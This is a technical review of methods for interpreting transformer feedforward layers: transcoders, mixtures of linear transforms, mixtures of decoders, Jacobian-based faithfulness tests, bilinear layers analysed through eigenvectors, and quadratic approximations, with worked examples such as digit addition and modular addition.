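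### Transcoders as switched write directions

A transcoder approximates the layer by

$$T(x)=\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j+c,\qquad a_j(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(e_j\cdot x-b_j).$$

Feature $j$ turns on when the input's component along $e_j$ exceeds the threshold $b_j$, and it then adds a multiple of $d_j$ to the output. Some versions keep only the $k$ strongest features instead. As long as the same features stay on, $T$ is linear apart from a constant, and its Jacobian is

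$$J_T(x)=\sum_{j\text{ on}} d_j\,e_j^{\top}.$$

Each active feature adds a rank-one term to the Jacobian, so with 50 active features the Jacobian has rank at most 50, even if the transcoder has a million features. Small changes to the input can move the output in at most 50 independent directions.

The real layer has no such rank limit. When no input coordinate is zero, the Jacobian of the absolute-value layer has 768 equal singular values, and a rank-50 matrix can reproduce at most 6.5 per cent of the sum of their squares. But if only a few coordinates are ever nonzero, a few features are enough to give the right output. The error caused by the rank limit depends on how many directions matter at a typical token.

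*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders on a model built so that each feedforward output is a non-negative combination of a few vectors from a fixed list. Transcoders recovered this structure better than sparse autoencoders on every metric. This held with limits of 4 and 16 active units, and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. The autoencoder has the easier task because it receives the output it must reconstruct, while the transcoder must predict that output from the layer's input. The result favours modelling the layer's computation over modelling its outputs, but it doesn't show how well a transcoder describes an ordinary layer, which isn't built to be sparse.

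### One map that is always on

A skip transcoder adds a single matrix $S$ that acts on every input:

$$T_{\text{skip}}(x)=Sx+\sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j+c.$$

Its Jacobian is $S$ plus the earlier sum, so it can have full rank. But $S$ is the same for every token, and the rank limit still applies to the rest of the Jacobian.

Setting $S=0$ gives back the ordinary transcoder, so adding $S$ cannot raise the lowest achievable reconstruction error. In GPT-2 small, $S$ adds about 0.6 million weights to the 37.7 million in the transcoders trained for comparison in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*. The gain should depend on the layer's linear recoverability. In layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where Whipp found that one linear map explains 99.6 per cent of the variance, $S$ alone could account for nearly all of it. In layer 8, where the figure was 22 per cent, the features would have to account for most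 of the variance.

There is less evidence that $S$ makes the model's predictions more accurate. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested a skip connection in a related setting in their preprint *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They kept only the 32 to 128 most active neurons at each token and trained linear corrections to repair the output. The skip connection lowered the reconstruction error but didn't bring the model's predictions any closer to the original model's.

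*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* also prints a few continuations generated by models with one layer replaced. In eight examples from Pythia-410m, the ordinary transcoder reproduced the original model's printed text three times and the skip transcoder did so once. In eight examples from GPT-2 small, the skip transcoder reproduced it once and the ordinary transcoder never did. Sixteen examples are too few to rank the two designs, but they give no sign that the skip connection helps much.

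### Maps of limited rank

Lindsey and colleagues replace each write direction with a matrix. Their sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT, has the form

$$M(x)=\sum_t \phi_t(x)\,U_tV_t\,x,\qquad \phi_t(x)=\phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t).$$

The gate $\phi_t$ works like a transcoder feature. When it is on, $V_t$ reads $r$ numbers from the stream, and $U_t$ maps them to an output. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, but a transform's output direction depends on what else the input contains.

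To keep most gates closed, training adds a penalty on $\phi_t(x)\,\|U_tV_t\|_F$, where $\|U_tV_t\|_F$ is the overall size of the matrix. Without that factor, training could halve every gate value and double every matrix, lowering the penalty without changing the output.

The Jacobian has two parts for each active transform:

$$J_M(x)=\sum_{t\text{ on}}\Big[\phi_t\,U_tV_t+\phi_t'\,(U_tV_tx)\,e_t^{\top}\Big].$$

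The second part describes how the output changes as the gate opens further. This change is along $U_tV_tx$, which lies in the span of $U_t$'s output directions, so the Jacobian's rank is at most the sum of the active transforms' ranks. Ten transforms of rank 32 can give a Jacobian of rank 320, and a single transform of rank 512 can give a higher rank than 500 transcoder features.

Lindsey and colleagues got their best results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by mixing transforms of different ranks. For each transform of rank 512, they used two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32. A transcoder feature has two vectors and a rank-$r$ transform has $2r+1$, so this set of 31 transforms has about as many weights as 2,600 features.

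Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders with equal numbers of weights on the model's middle layer. With the same number of units active, the mixtures had a much lower reconstruction error, and the smallest ones did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute (32 times as many weights and 32 times as many training steps). The largest transcoders had about 10 million features, so the smallest mixtures had about as many weights as a transcoder with 300,000 features, which is enough for about 3,800 transforms. The transcoders seemed to stop improving at the largest sizes, though the researchers say poor tuning may be the reason.

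The comparison favors the mixture because it counts a rank-512 matrix and a transcoder feature with a single write direction each as one active unit. Even if fifty active transforms are all of the smallest kind, their ranks add up to 1,600. If both methods could use the same number of weights per token, a transcoder could have at least 32 times as many active features, and the gap would shrink or perhaps reverse. Counting a transform as one unit makes sense only if what it does can be described briefly.

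Such descriptions are hard to find. The gates are about as readable as transcoder features: one high-rank transform is active on full stops, and another on text in Spanish. To find out what the matrices do, Lindsey and colleagues first trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream before and after the layer. They then looked for the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly, using

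$$e_i^{\top}\,U_tV_t\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of a feature before the layer and $e_i$ is the direction that detects a feature after it. The strongest pairs made little sense. The suspected cause is interference: with thousands of directions that aren't perpendicular, many pairs have a sizeable product although the features never occur together.

Attribution graphs, which show which features influenced others on one prompt, worked better. In these graphs, a transform labels the connections that pass through it. Some labels were informative, but many connections ran through transforms that respond to common words such as "is". In one case a "France" feature fed a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, so the label added nothing to the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues call their results preliminary and incomplete, and concede that these graphs are more unwieldy than those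 built from transcoders. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

### Measuring agreement between Jacobians

To test mechanistic faithfulness, Lindsey and colleagues compared the Jacobians of the replacement and the original layer. They treated each matrix as one long vector and took the cosine similarity,

$$\frac{\langle J_{\mathrm{FF}},J_M\rangle}{\|J_{\mathrm{FF}}\|_F\,\|J_M\|_F},$$

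averaged over tokens. A score of 1 means that the two respond alike to every small change in the input, apart from an overall scale. They ran this test on an 18-layer model from earlier Anthropic work and not on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the reconstruction and faithfulness results come from different models. The mixtures scored substantially higher than transcoders with the same number of active units. Larger transcoders also scored worse than smaller ones, while the mixtures' scores held up better.

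Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to the rank limit. Shabalin and Piotrowski's measurements suggest that the rank limit is only part of the explanation. They applied the same test to Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's set of transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where about 47 features are active at a time, the agreement was about 0.3, so even with the best choice of scale, the transcoder's Jacobian accounts for only about 9 per cent of the sum of the squared entries of the true Jacobian.

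The transcoders use poor directions for their rank, since a matrix of the same rank can do better. Keeping an equal number of the layer's own most active neurons gave scores 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders in the late layers of the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models. The rank limit is the same because each neuron contributes a rank-one term. Shabalin and Piotrowski also computed the highest score that any matrix of that rank could reach, by truncating the SVD of the true Jacobian, and found that the neurons achieve most of it.

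Nearly all of the remaining agreement comes from features whose read and write directions both closely match those of a single neuron. At layer 22, these features alone score as high as the whole transcoder, and the others together score about 0.05. The neurons have an advantage in this test because each neuron's term is itself a term of the layer's Jacobian. Comparing derivatives can't settle whether a transcoder's other directions are features that the model uses.

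A perfect score may not be desirable, because superposition should blur the Jacobian, as Olah points out. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the derivative will have one large singular value for the feature and nine small ones for everything else those neurons do. If the large value is 3 and the small ones are 1, a replacement that captures the feature exactly and nothing else has a cosine similarity of $3/\sqrt{18}\approx0.71$. Neurons also reproduce the small singular values, which may be part of why they score well.

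The score can also depend heavily on a few entries. Gemma 3 rescales each feedforward output before adding it to the stream. Shabalin and Piotrowski had to undo this rescaling because otherwise fewer than ten neurons or features dominated the similarity in many layers. A single fixed matrix might also score well if the layer's Jacobians have a lot in common. Neither study reports a score for such a matrix, so it isn't clear how much of the mixtures' advantage comes from switching between maps.

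Jacobian agreement can serve as a training objective as well as a test. Computing both matrices for every token would be very expensive, but for a random vector $v$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1,

$$E_v\,\big\|J_{\mathrm{FF}}v-J_Tv\big\|^2=\big\|J_{\mathrm{FF}}-J_T\big\|_F^2,$$

and each product with $v$ is cheap. This is how Olah trained the transcoder of the absolute-value layer that no longer memorised the repeated input. The objective has a loophole. A feature with large weights and a very negative offset is barely active but has a large slope, so it can improve the Jacobian at almost no cost under a penalty on activation strength. Olah found that a penalty closer to counting active features makes this much less of a problem.

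### Full-rank maps with shared weights

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* uses full-rank matrices, which would normally need far too many weights. A separate output matrix for each of the 86,015 maps in its largest replacement would take 2.16 trillion weights for one layer of a three-billion-parameter model. The mixture of decoders, or MxD, avoids this by sharing. With vectors as columns, its formula is

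$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\sum_n a_n(x)\,W_n\,h(x),\qquad W_n=\mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D.$$

Here $h(x)$ is a hidden vector of the same length as the original layer's, $D$ is one output matrix that all the maps share, and $c_n$ is a list of scaling factors, one per output coordinate. The replacement layer keeps only the $K$ largest gate values $a_n(x)$. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal can be undone, so it doesn't change the rank, and every $W_n$ has the same rank as $D$. The trained maps were at 99 per cent of full rank.

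The maps act on $h(x)$ and not on $x$. Since $h(x)$ has already passed through an activation function, and all of its coordinates can be nonzero, an MxD is not a sum of switched linear maps of the layer's input. Taking the shared factor out of the sum makes this plain:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\Big(\sum_n a_n(x)\,c_n\Big)\odot D\,h(x).$$

The right-hand factor, $D\,h(x)$, is an ordinary feedforward layer. The gates only turn its output coordinates up or down.

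| Replacement | What one unit does | Rank of a unit | Vectors per unit | Dense hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | writes a fixed direction | 1 | 2 | no |
| MOLT | applies its own matrix to $x$ | 32 to 512 | 65 to 1,025 | no |
| MxD | rescales a shared layer's output | full | 2 | yes |

The researchers trained replacements for layers in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4b and Llama-3.2-3B on 480 million tokens of web text. MxDs raised the model's prediction error less than transcoders and skip transcoders did at every sparsity level tested. With few units active, their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. The MxD matched the original text in eleven of the sixteen printed continuations, and the transcoder matched it in three.

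These results are weak evidence about whether the pieces explain the layer, because an MxD can reproduce the layer without using them. If one map is always on and multiplies every coordinate by 1, and the others contribute nothing, the MxD can copy the original weights into $h$ and $D$ and have no error. Two of the paper's findings suggest that training moves some way towards this solution. MxDs learned by themselves to keep one map on for all inputs, although the researchers could also train them without such a map and get only slightly worse results. The error also depended strongly on whether $h(x)$ had the same form as the original. For Llama-3.2-3B, a gated hidden layer with the original's activation function gave an error almost ten times smaller than an ungated one. One could check how much the gates matter by fixing the scaling factors at their average over many tokens and measuring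 how much worse the predictions get.

The interpretability tests mostly concern the gates. On 24 tasks such as recognising a news topic or a programming language, the best single MxD gate did about as well as the best transcoder feature, and on ten tasks about people's surnames it did slightly worse. These tests used the gate's value before the weaker gates are set to zero, which is just a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. They show that some gates respond to a topic, but not what the map behind the gate does with it. A steering experiment tested the maps more directly. The researchers strongly amplified one map at a time while the model wrote short texts, and two language models rated how much the texts shared a theme and how fluent they were. MxDs and transcoders scored about the same.

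Lindsey and colleagues suspect that their low-rank transforms are better suited to narrow, interpretable jobs, and they say more work is needed to compare the two designs. The closest evidence is an experiment in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* with an earlier low-rank mixture. The mixture's accuracy dropped noticeably as the rank fell, and the paper concludes that the most faithful replacements need full rank. But all the maps in that design write to the same $R$ directions, so a small $R$ restricts the output of the whole replacement. Each transform in a MOLT has its own $U_t$, so together the transforms can write in any direction. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a single map needs full rank.

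### The layer as its own mixture

Written neuron by neuron, the frozen-gate map of a gated layer is already a sum of switched linear maps. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the two directions that neuron $i$ reads and $v_i$ is the direction it writes, then

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\;v_iu_i^{\top}x.$$

*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* describes the hidden part of such a layer as a mixture of rank-one linear maps in this sense. The mixture isn't sparse, however, because SiLU is almost never exactly zero. The same is true of GELU, which Gemma 3 4B uses instead, so all 10,240 neurons in a layer can contribute to every token.

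Shabalin and Piotrowski make this mixture sparse by keeping only the most active neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, pruning alone gives a reconstruction error larger than the variance of the layer's output. Applying a single trained matrix to the pruned output repairs most of the damage to the model's predictions. The predictions are then closer to the original model's than they are with transcoders, although transcoders still reconstruct the layer's output more accurately. The same happened in the other models they tested. Part of what a transcoder learns therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

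The comparison measures the difference between the two models' predictions. The repair matrix was trained partly on that difference, which gave it a slight advantage over a transcoder trained only to reconstruct the layer. The Gemma Scope transcoders scored better than pruned neurons on the completeness of the attribution graphs when 10 to 100 units were active per token.

Another option is to train a model with sparse layers from the start. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced all the feedforward layers of a language model with large collections of single linear neurons and used a gate to select a tiny fraction of them for each token. This lowered perplexity at equal compute across a range of budgets, and removing the neurons' usual activation function contributed to the improvement. Each layer in such a model is itself a set of switched rank-one maps, so there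 is no approximation to check for faithfulness, but the approach doesn't help explain the models people already use.

### Adding 6 and 9

Addition is the clearest example of what a transform might do better than a transcoder. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found transcoder features that each handle one combination of final digits. One feature activates when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Covering every ordered pair of digits this way takes 100 features.

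Other researchers have found signs that language models arrange numbers geometrically. Suppose the model places the ten digits around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that 6 sits at 216 degrees. Adding 9 then means turning the circle by $9\times36=324$ degrees, which is the same as turning it back by 36:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.59\\-0.59&0.81\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.81\\-0.59\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

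The result lies at 180 degrees, where the model represents the digit 5. The same matrix adds 9 to any other digit, so one transform, active when the second number ends in 9, could replace ten lookup features, and ten transforms could replace all 100. If the circle lay in two coordinates of the stream, an MxD couldn't do this with its gates, because rescaling two coordinates doesn't rotate anything, and its dense hidden layer would have to perform the rotation.

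Ten transforms of rank 2 use 50 vectors, compared with 200 for the lookup features. The smallest transforms that Lindsey and colleagues trained have rank 32, and ten of those use 650. Transforms would save vectors only if training produced maps of the right size or if each transform also computed something else.

The lookup features were observed, but the geometric half is an argument for the method. Lindsey and colleagues rely on other work for the arrangement of numbers, and no published test seems to show a trained transform performing such a rotation. Their criticism of the lookup table also assumes that the table comes from the transcoder rather than the model.

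Shabalin and Piotrowski make that assumption less secure with a case from Llama-3.1-8B, where the transcoder features for addition are largely copies of the layer's own neurons. Earlier work had traced base-10 addition in this model to 28 neurons in layer 18's feedforward layer. These neurons respond at regular intervals as the numbers grow, and write to a small set of directions. In three public transcoders for the model, most features that write to those directions closely copy the neurons and have similar patterns of activity over pairs of numbers. Removing these features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect.

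Neurons with repeating responses don't have to store sums one at a time. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles of the two digits, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,\qquad \sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Each of the four products multiplies a value computed from one digit by a value computed from the other. A strongly active gated neuron computes roughly such a product, because SiLU leaves large positive values almost unchanged. Four neurons that multiplied exactly would add any two digits on the circle without switching between maps. It is unknown whether Llama's 28 neurons work this way, but a description in terms of products would be shorter than one in terms of the 100 lookup features or the ten rotations.

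## What can be read from the weights if the layer is bilinear or polynomial?

Every neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies exactly, like the four neurons that could add digits on a circle. The layer is nonlinear, but the linear algebra of symmetric matrices describes it completely. Researchers have used this by training models with bilinear layers and by approximating ordinary layers with quadratic functions.

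### A matrix for each output direction

Let neuron $i$ read the directions $g_i$ and $u_i$ and write the direction $v_i$. Choose an output direction $r$, such as the one that raises the score of a particular word. The layer's output along $r$ is

$$\sum_i (r\cdot v_i)(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x)=x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\sum_i (r\cdot v_i)\,\big(g_iu_i^{\top}+u_ig_i^{\top}\big).$$

The order of the two factors in each product makes no difference, so averaging both orders makes $Q$ symmetric without changing the output. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $e_j$, directions that it only stretches, each by a factor $\lambda_j$ called the eigenvalue. With the $e_j$ at unit length,

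$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_j \lambda_j\,(e_j\cdot x)^2.$$

The output along $r$ is therefore a weighted sum of squares, with no cross terms between eigenvectors. Unlike a Jacobian or a frozen-gate map, this description holds for every input.

The simplest case is the product $x_1x_2$:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad x_1x_2=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2.$$

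The eigenvalues are $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the eigenvectors lie along the two diagonals. If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two squares cancel. If both are 1, only the first square remains, and the output is 1. A pair of opposite eigenvalues can therefore work like a logical AND.

Each output direction has its own $Q$. In a 768-dimensional stream, 768 output directions with up to 768 eigenvectors each give as many as $589{,}824$ in total. Only eigenvectors of the same $Q$ have to be perpendicular, so the full collection could in principle match more features than the stream has dimensions. But the analyst has to choose the output directions first.

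The idea of using bilinear layers for interpretability comes from Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. In a ReLU layer, the only general way to find out which neurons are on is to run the layer. In a bilinear layer, the factor that scales each neuron is a linear function of the input. If the input is a sum of features, $x=\sum_j a_jd_j$, the output along $r$ becomes

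$$\sum_{j,k}a_ja_k\,d_j^{\top}Q\,d_k.$$

Each number $d_j^{\top}Qd_k$ depends only on the weights and the feature directions, so it is the same for all text. With 30 active features there are 465 terms, counting each feature's interaction with itself. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. Sharkey hoped that researchers could understand how a layer constructs its features instead of listing them all, and called this part of the note speculative. With 32,000 input features, the full table has about 512 million pairs for every output direction, and the approach helps only if nearly all of those entries are negligible.

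### Eigenvectors of digits

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues first tried the method on image classifiers with a single bilinear layer (*Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024; ICLR 2025). For each handwritten digit, they took $r$ to be the direction that raises that digit's score, computed the eigenvectors of $Q$, and mapped them back to pixels.

Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The top eigenvectors of networks trained from different random seeds had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had earlier found in *Weight-based Decomposition* that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

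They also tried a puzzle with a known answer, in which a network had to detect images that resembled either a particular "1" or its photographic negative. The leading eigenvector $e$ reproduced the hidden target. The test favours the method, because $(e\cdot x)^2$ is large for inputs that match either $e$ or its opposite. Pearce and colleagues had to train their own bilinear network for the puzzle because the method doesn't apply to the original network.

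The clean images depended on training with noise. Without noise, some eigenvectors picked out pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. The researchers used those eigenvectors to design a mask over the edge pixels, and adding the mask to digit images made the network misclassify them. This is good causal evidence that the eigenvectors described something the network used, even where it wasn't a sensible feature.

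An eigenvector can also mix several features. Suppose the directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ detect two features that never occur together, so that at least one of the readings $d_1\cdot x$ and $d_2\cdot x$ is always zero. Then

$$\big((d_1+d_2)\cdot x\big)^2=(d_1\cdot x)^2+(d_2\cdot x)^2$$

on every input that occurs, and a single eigenvector along $d_1+d_2$ can do the work of two. Pearce and colleagues expect such mixtures in language models, where most features are inactive at any one token. They add that perpendicular eigenvectors may split a feature between them.

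The method also becomes unwieldy with depth. One can treat each eigenvector as an output direction of the layer below and decompose again. But with 768 dimensions, three layers give 453 million eigenvectors for one starting direction, even without counting attention.

### Negation in a small language model

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders. Their main example is an output feature in layer 4 of a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The feature is active on words such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely.

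The interactions that drive this feature resemble an AND. Input features for negation words interact strongly with input features that predict negative words such as "sad", while neither kind has much effect alone. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, are much larger in magnitude than the rest, much like the two eigenvalues of $x_1x_2$. An approximation that uses only those two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 on only the inputs where the feature is active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, and their evidence for it consists of weights and correlations. They don't report how removing the two eigenvectors affects the model's predictions.

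They then measured many features at about two-thirds depth in three models, the largest with 335 million parameters. With a single eigenvector per feature, the average correlation was about 0.65, which corresponds to about 42 per cent of the variance. With two eigenvectors, most features exceeded a correlation of 0.75.

These averages cover only inputs on which the feature is active, so they don't measure how often the approximation is large when the feature is inactive. For a feature that is active on 1 per cent of tokens, these false positives could easily outnumber the true positives. Pearce and colleagues say that correlations are generally lower when inactive inputs are included, and they attribute this to noise.

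The result also depends on the autoencoder. For the largest model, the researchers trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the previous one. The average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Since the language model's weights stayed the same, low rank is partly a property of the output directions the autoencoder finds. A method that starts from the weights therefore still depends on activations to choose those directions.

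### The cost of a bilinear model

Sharkey pointed out that Shazeer's comparison, in which the bilinear layer came close to SwiGLU, covered only models of about 120 million parameters. Pearce and colleagues added a comparison on the children's stories, using six-layer models of about 30 million parameters. The table gives the final prediction error, with the middle column showing results for a gated layer that uses ReLU in place of SiLU.

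| Training budget | Bilinear | Gated ReLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model has a perplexity about 1.6 per cent higher than SwiGLU's. The difference almost disappears when the models are trained for the same amount of time, because the bilinear layer is faster to compute, although better-optimised code for the other layers could restore the difference. Neither comparison provides much evidence about models with billions of parameters.

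An existing gated model can also become bilinear through further training. The activation function $z/(1+e^{-\beta z})$ is SiLU at $\beta=1$ and the straight line $z/2$ at $\beta=0$, which makes the layer bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered $\beta$ to zero in TinyLlama-1.1B over 120 million tokens, then trained for 280 million more. The final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training with the original activation function. This corresponds to about 5 per cent higher perplexity, and the gap was still shrinking. However, the converted model's eigenvectors describe its new weights, and the original model may have computed the same predictions differently.

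### Turning an ordinary layer into a quadratic

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and find the quadratic function closest to one of its layers. Belrose and Rigg's method for the linear fit extends to higher degrees. They add the products $x_kx_l$ to the inputs and solve the same regression. For Gaussian inputs, they show how to reduce the required averages to one-dimensional integrals. Their method also covers gated layers.

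The answer for an ungated layer has a simple form. Just as the best linear map is the average Jacobian, the quadratic part along an output direction $r$ is half the average matrix of second derivatives:

$$Q=\tfrac12\sum_i (r\cdot v_i)\,E\big[s''(w_i\cdot x+b_i)\big]\,w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

Here $w_i$ is the only input direction that affects neuron $i$, and each neuron is weighted in proportion to the average second derivative of its activation function. ReLU's slope changes only at zero, so for ReLU this average is the probability density of the preactivation at zero.

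For a single ReLU neuron with a Gaussian preactivation, this gives the following shares of explained variance:

| Inputs that turn the neuron on | Best line | Best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 97% |
| 10% | 27% | 68% |
| 2.3% | 9% | 35% |

A quadratic approximates the layer much better than a linear map does, but it is still poor for neurons that are rarely on. For the absolute-value layer with symmetric Gaussian inputs, a linear map explains none of the variance, while a quadratic explains 88 per cent.

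*nn2poly* (2024) describes an older method that uses a Taylor expansion of the activation function instead of a least-squares fit. The expansion is accurate near the point it is taken around but can be badly wrong elsewhere. For example, the quadratic expansion of GELU around zero gives 5.1 at $z=3$, where the true value is 3.0. A least-squares fit spreads its error over the inputs that are likely to occur.

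Belrose and Rigg found quadratic approximations to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits, that explained more than 95 per cent of its output variance. They measured this on samples from a mixture of Gaussians built to resemble the digits. Between about 500 and 4,000 training steps, the linear fit became much worse while the quadratic fit hardly changed, which suggests that the network was learning mostly quadratic structure then.

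Their test of the linear fit is stronger because it changed the inputs of the real network. They removed the fit's ten input singular directions from the images, one after another. The network's accuracy fell below 50 per cent after four removals and close to chance after all ten, out of 784 dimensions, although a person could still read the digits.

The quadratic is hard to compute because 784 pixels give 307,720 distinct products, so the regression needs a covariance table with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg could not solve this directly for the Gaussian mixture, so they started from the solution for a standard Gaussian and improved it by gradient descent. They consider degree two the practical limit for direct calculation and mention transformers only as future work. Digits are also an unusually easy case, because a mixture of Gaussians imitates them well.

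### Why 16 products recovered so little

Whipp looked for quadratic structure in the 36 layers from the depth survey. Whipp kept the exact linear fit fixed and trained a small bilinear term to predict what the fit missed. The term had 16 products, each with two read directions and one write direction, and training stopped when held-out error no longer improved.

Adding the products raised explained variance by a median of less than 1 percentage point and by at most 13 points, in layer 2 of Pythia-160m. Across the 36 layers, the gain was almost uncorrelated with how nonlinear the layer was (correlation 0.004). In llama-160m, for example, the linear map left 61 per cent of the variance unexplained in layer 4, and the products recovered only 0.4 points of it. In layer 1 it left 53 per cent unexplained, and the products recovered 7.8 points. Whipp concludes that the unexplained part is higher-order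 or distributed over many units, but acknowledges that more products or a different kind of function might recover more.

The limit of 16 products could produce this result even if the layers were close to quadratic. With 16 products, the bilinear term's output can vary in at most 16 directions. In the absolute-value layer, all 768 outputs are independent and equally variable, so 16 directions hold at most $16/768$, or about 2 per cent, of the variance. The full quadratic would explain 88 per cent of that layer's variance, but a version with 16 products would explain less than 2 per cent. A real layer's variance may be concentrated in fewer directions, which would loosen this bound. Still, each feedforward layer in llama-160m has 3,072 neurons that each multiply two functions of the input, and 16 products can replace very few of them.

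This would also explain why the gain doesn't correlate with how nonlinear the layer is. A 16-product term does well when the quadratic part lies along a few output directions, whatever the overall size of the nonlinear part.

Whipp's own control experiment supports this explanation. For four layers, Whipp also trained a small feedforward network with 768 GELU neurons to replace the whole layer. The values of $R^2$ were:

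| Model and layer | Linear map | With 16 products | 768 GELU neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.954 | 0.956 | 0.960 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | 0.736 | 0.746 | 0.768 |
| llama-160m, layer 1 | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 |
| llama-160m, layer 10 | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 |

The GELU network recovers only 12 to 14 per cent of the variance that the linear map misses. In GPT-2 small, it uses the same kind of neuron as the original layer, so its poor result can't be due to a low degree or the wrong kind of function. It may be limited by having a quarter of the original's neurons or by training on only about 24,000 tokens. In layer 1 of llama-160m, 16 products do almost as well as 768 neurons, so a few products can capture a good deal when the layer has the right structure.

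Low degree probably matters too, since a quadratic can't reproduce a neuron that is rarely on. Using several hundred products instead of 16 would help separate the explanations. If the gain stayed small, degree or the choice of polynomials would be the likelier cause. Fitting every product is impractical because a 768-dimensional input has 295,296 of them, but averaging a GELU layer's second derivatives over recorded activations would give the best quadratic if the inputs are roughly Gaussian.

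Explained variance can understate what the products contribute, as it did in layer 0 of llama-160m. In layer 3 of that model, the products cut the rise in perplexity from 40 points to 12. In Pythia-160m, they cut it from 63 points to 33 in layer 1 and from 56 to 27 in layer 2. From layer 4 onwards they made almost no difference. Whipp found the early-layer improvements again when repeating the test on *Moby-Dick*, so in some early layers a few products carry information that later layers depend on.

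### A layer that computes an integral

Some layers have a short description that no decomposition into a few linear maps or products would produce directly. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that computes $a + b$ modulo 59. Its attention is fixed to weight all tokens equally, and its feedforward layer has 512 ReLU neurons.

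The model places each number on several circles, each with its own angular step $k$. Attention averages the positions of $a$ and $b$, and the average points at the angle $\theta=k(a+b)/2$. The correct answer lies at $k(a+b)$, so the feedforward layer has to double the angle. No linear map can do this. Adding 180 degrees to $\theta$ reverses the input vector, so a linear map without an offset would reverse its output, but the direction at angle $2\theta$ stays the same.

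Earlier researchers had established that the layer doubles the angle by running it on every pair of numbers. Yip and colleagues explained how. Almost every neuron works mainly on one circle. It has a phase $\phi_i$, takes the ReLU of $\cos(\theta+\phi_i)$, and contributes to the score of each possible answer $c$ in proportion to $\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$. The output phase is twice the input phase, and the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Apart from a factor that depends on $a-b$, the sum over neurons therefore approximates an integral:

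$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos(\theta+\phi)\big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve, where its phase sets the rectangle's position and its weights set the width. The method works because a wave cut off by ReLU contains a component at twice the original frequency, and doubling the output phases keeps that component and cancels the linear part.

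A bilinear layer could double an angle with two products per circle, since $\cos2\theta=(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)(\cos\theta-\sin\theta)$ and $\sin2\theta=2\sin\theta\cos\theta$. But the trained layer uses ReLU and isn't quadratic. Apart from the effect of its offsets, doubling its input doubles its output, whereas doubling the input of a bilinear layer quadruples the output.

For the four circles in the main model, the sum over neurons differs from the integral by 3 to 5 per cent on average. Yip and colleagues also used the weights to compute guaranteed upper bounds on this error without trying every input. These bounds are 48 to 70 per cent, which is informative because it is below 100 per cent, but more than ten times the true error. They are loose because the proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and ignores errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles.

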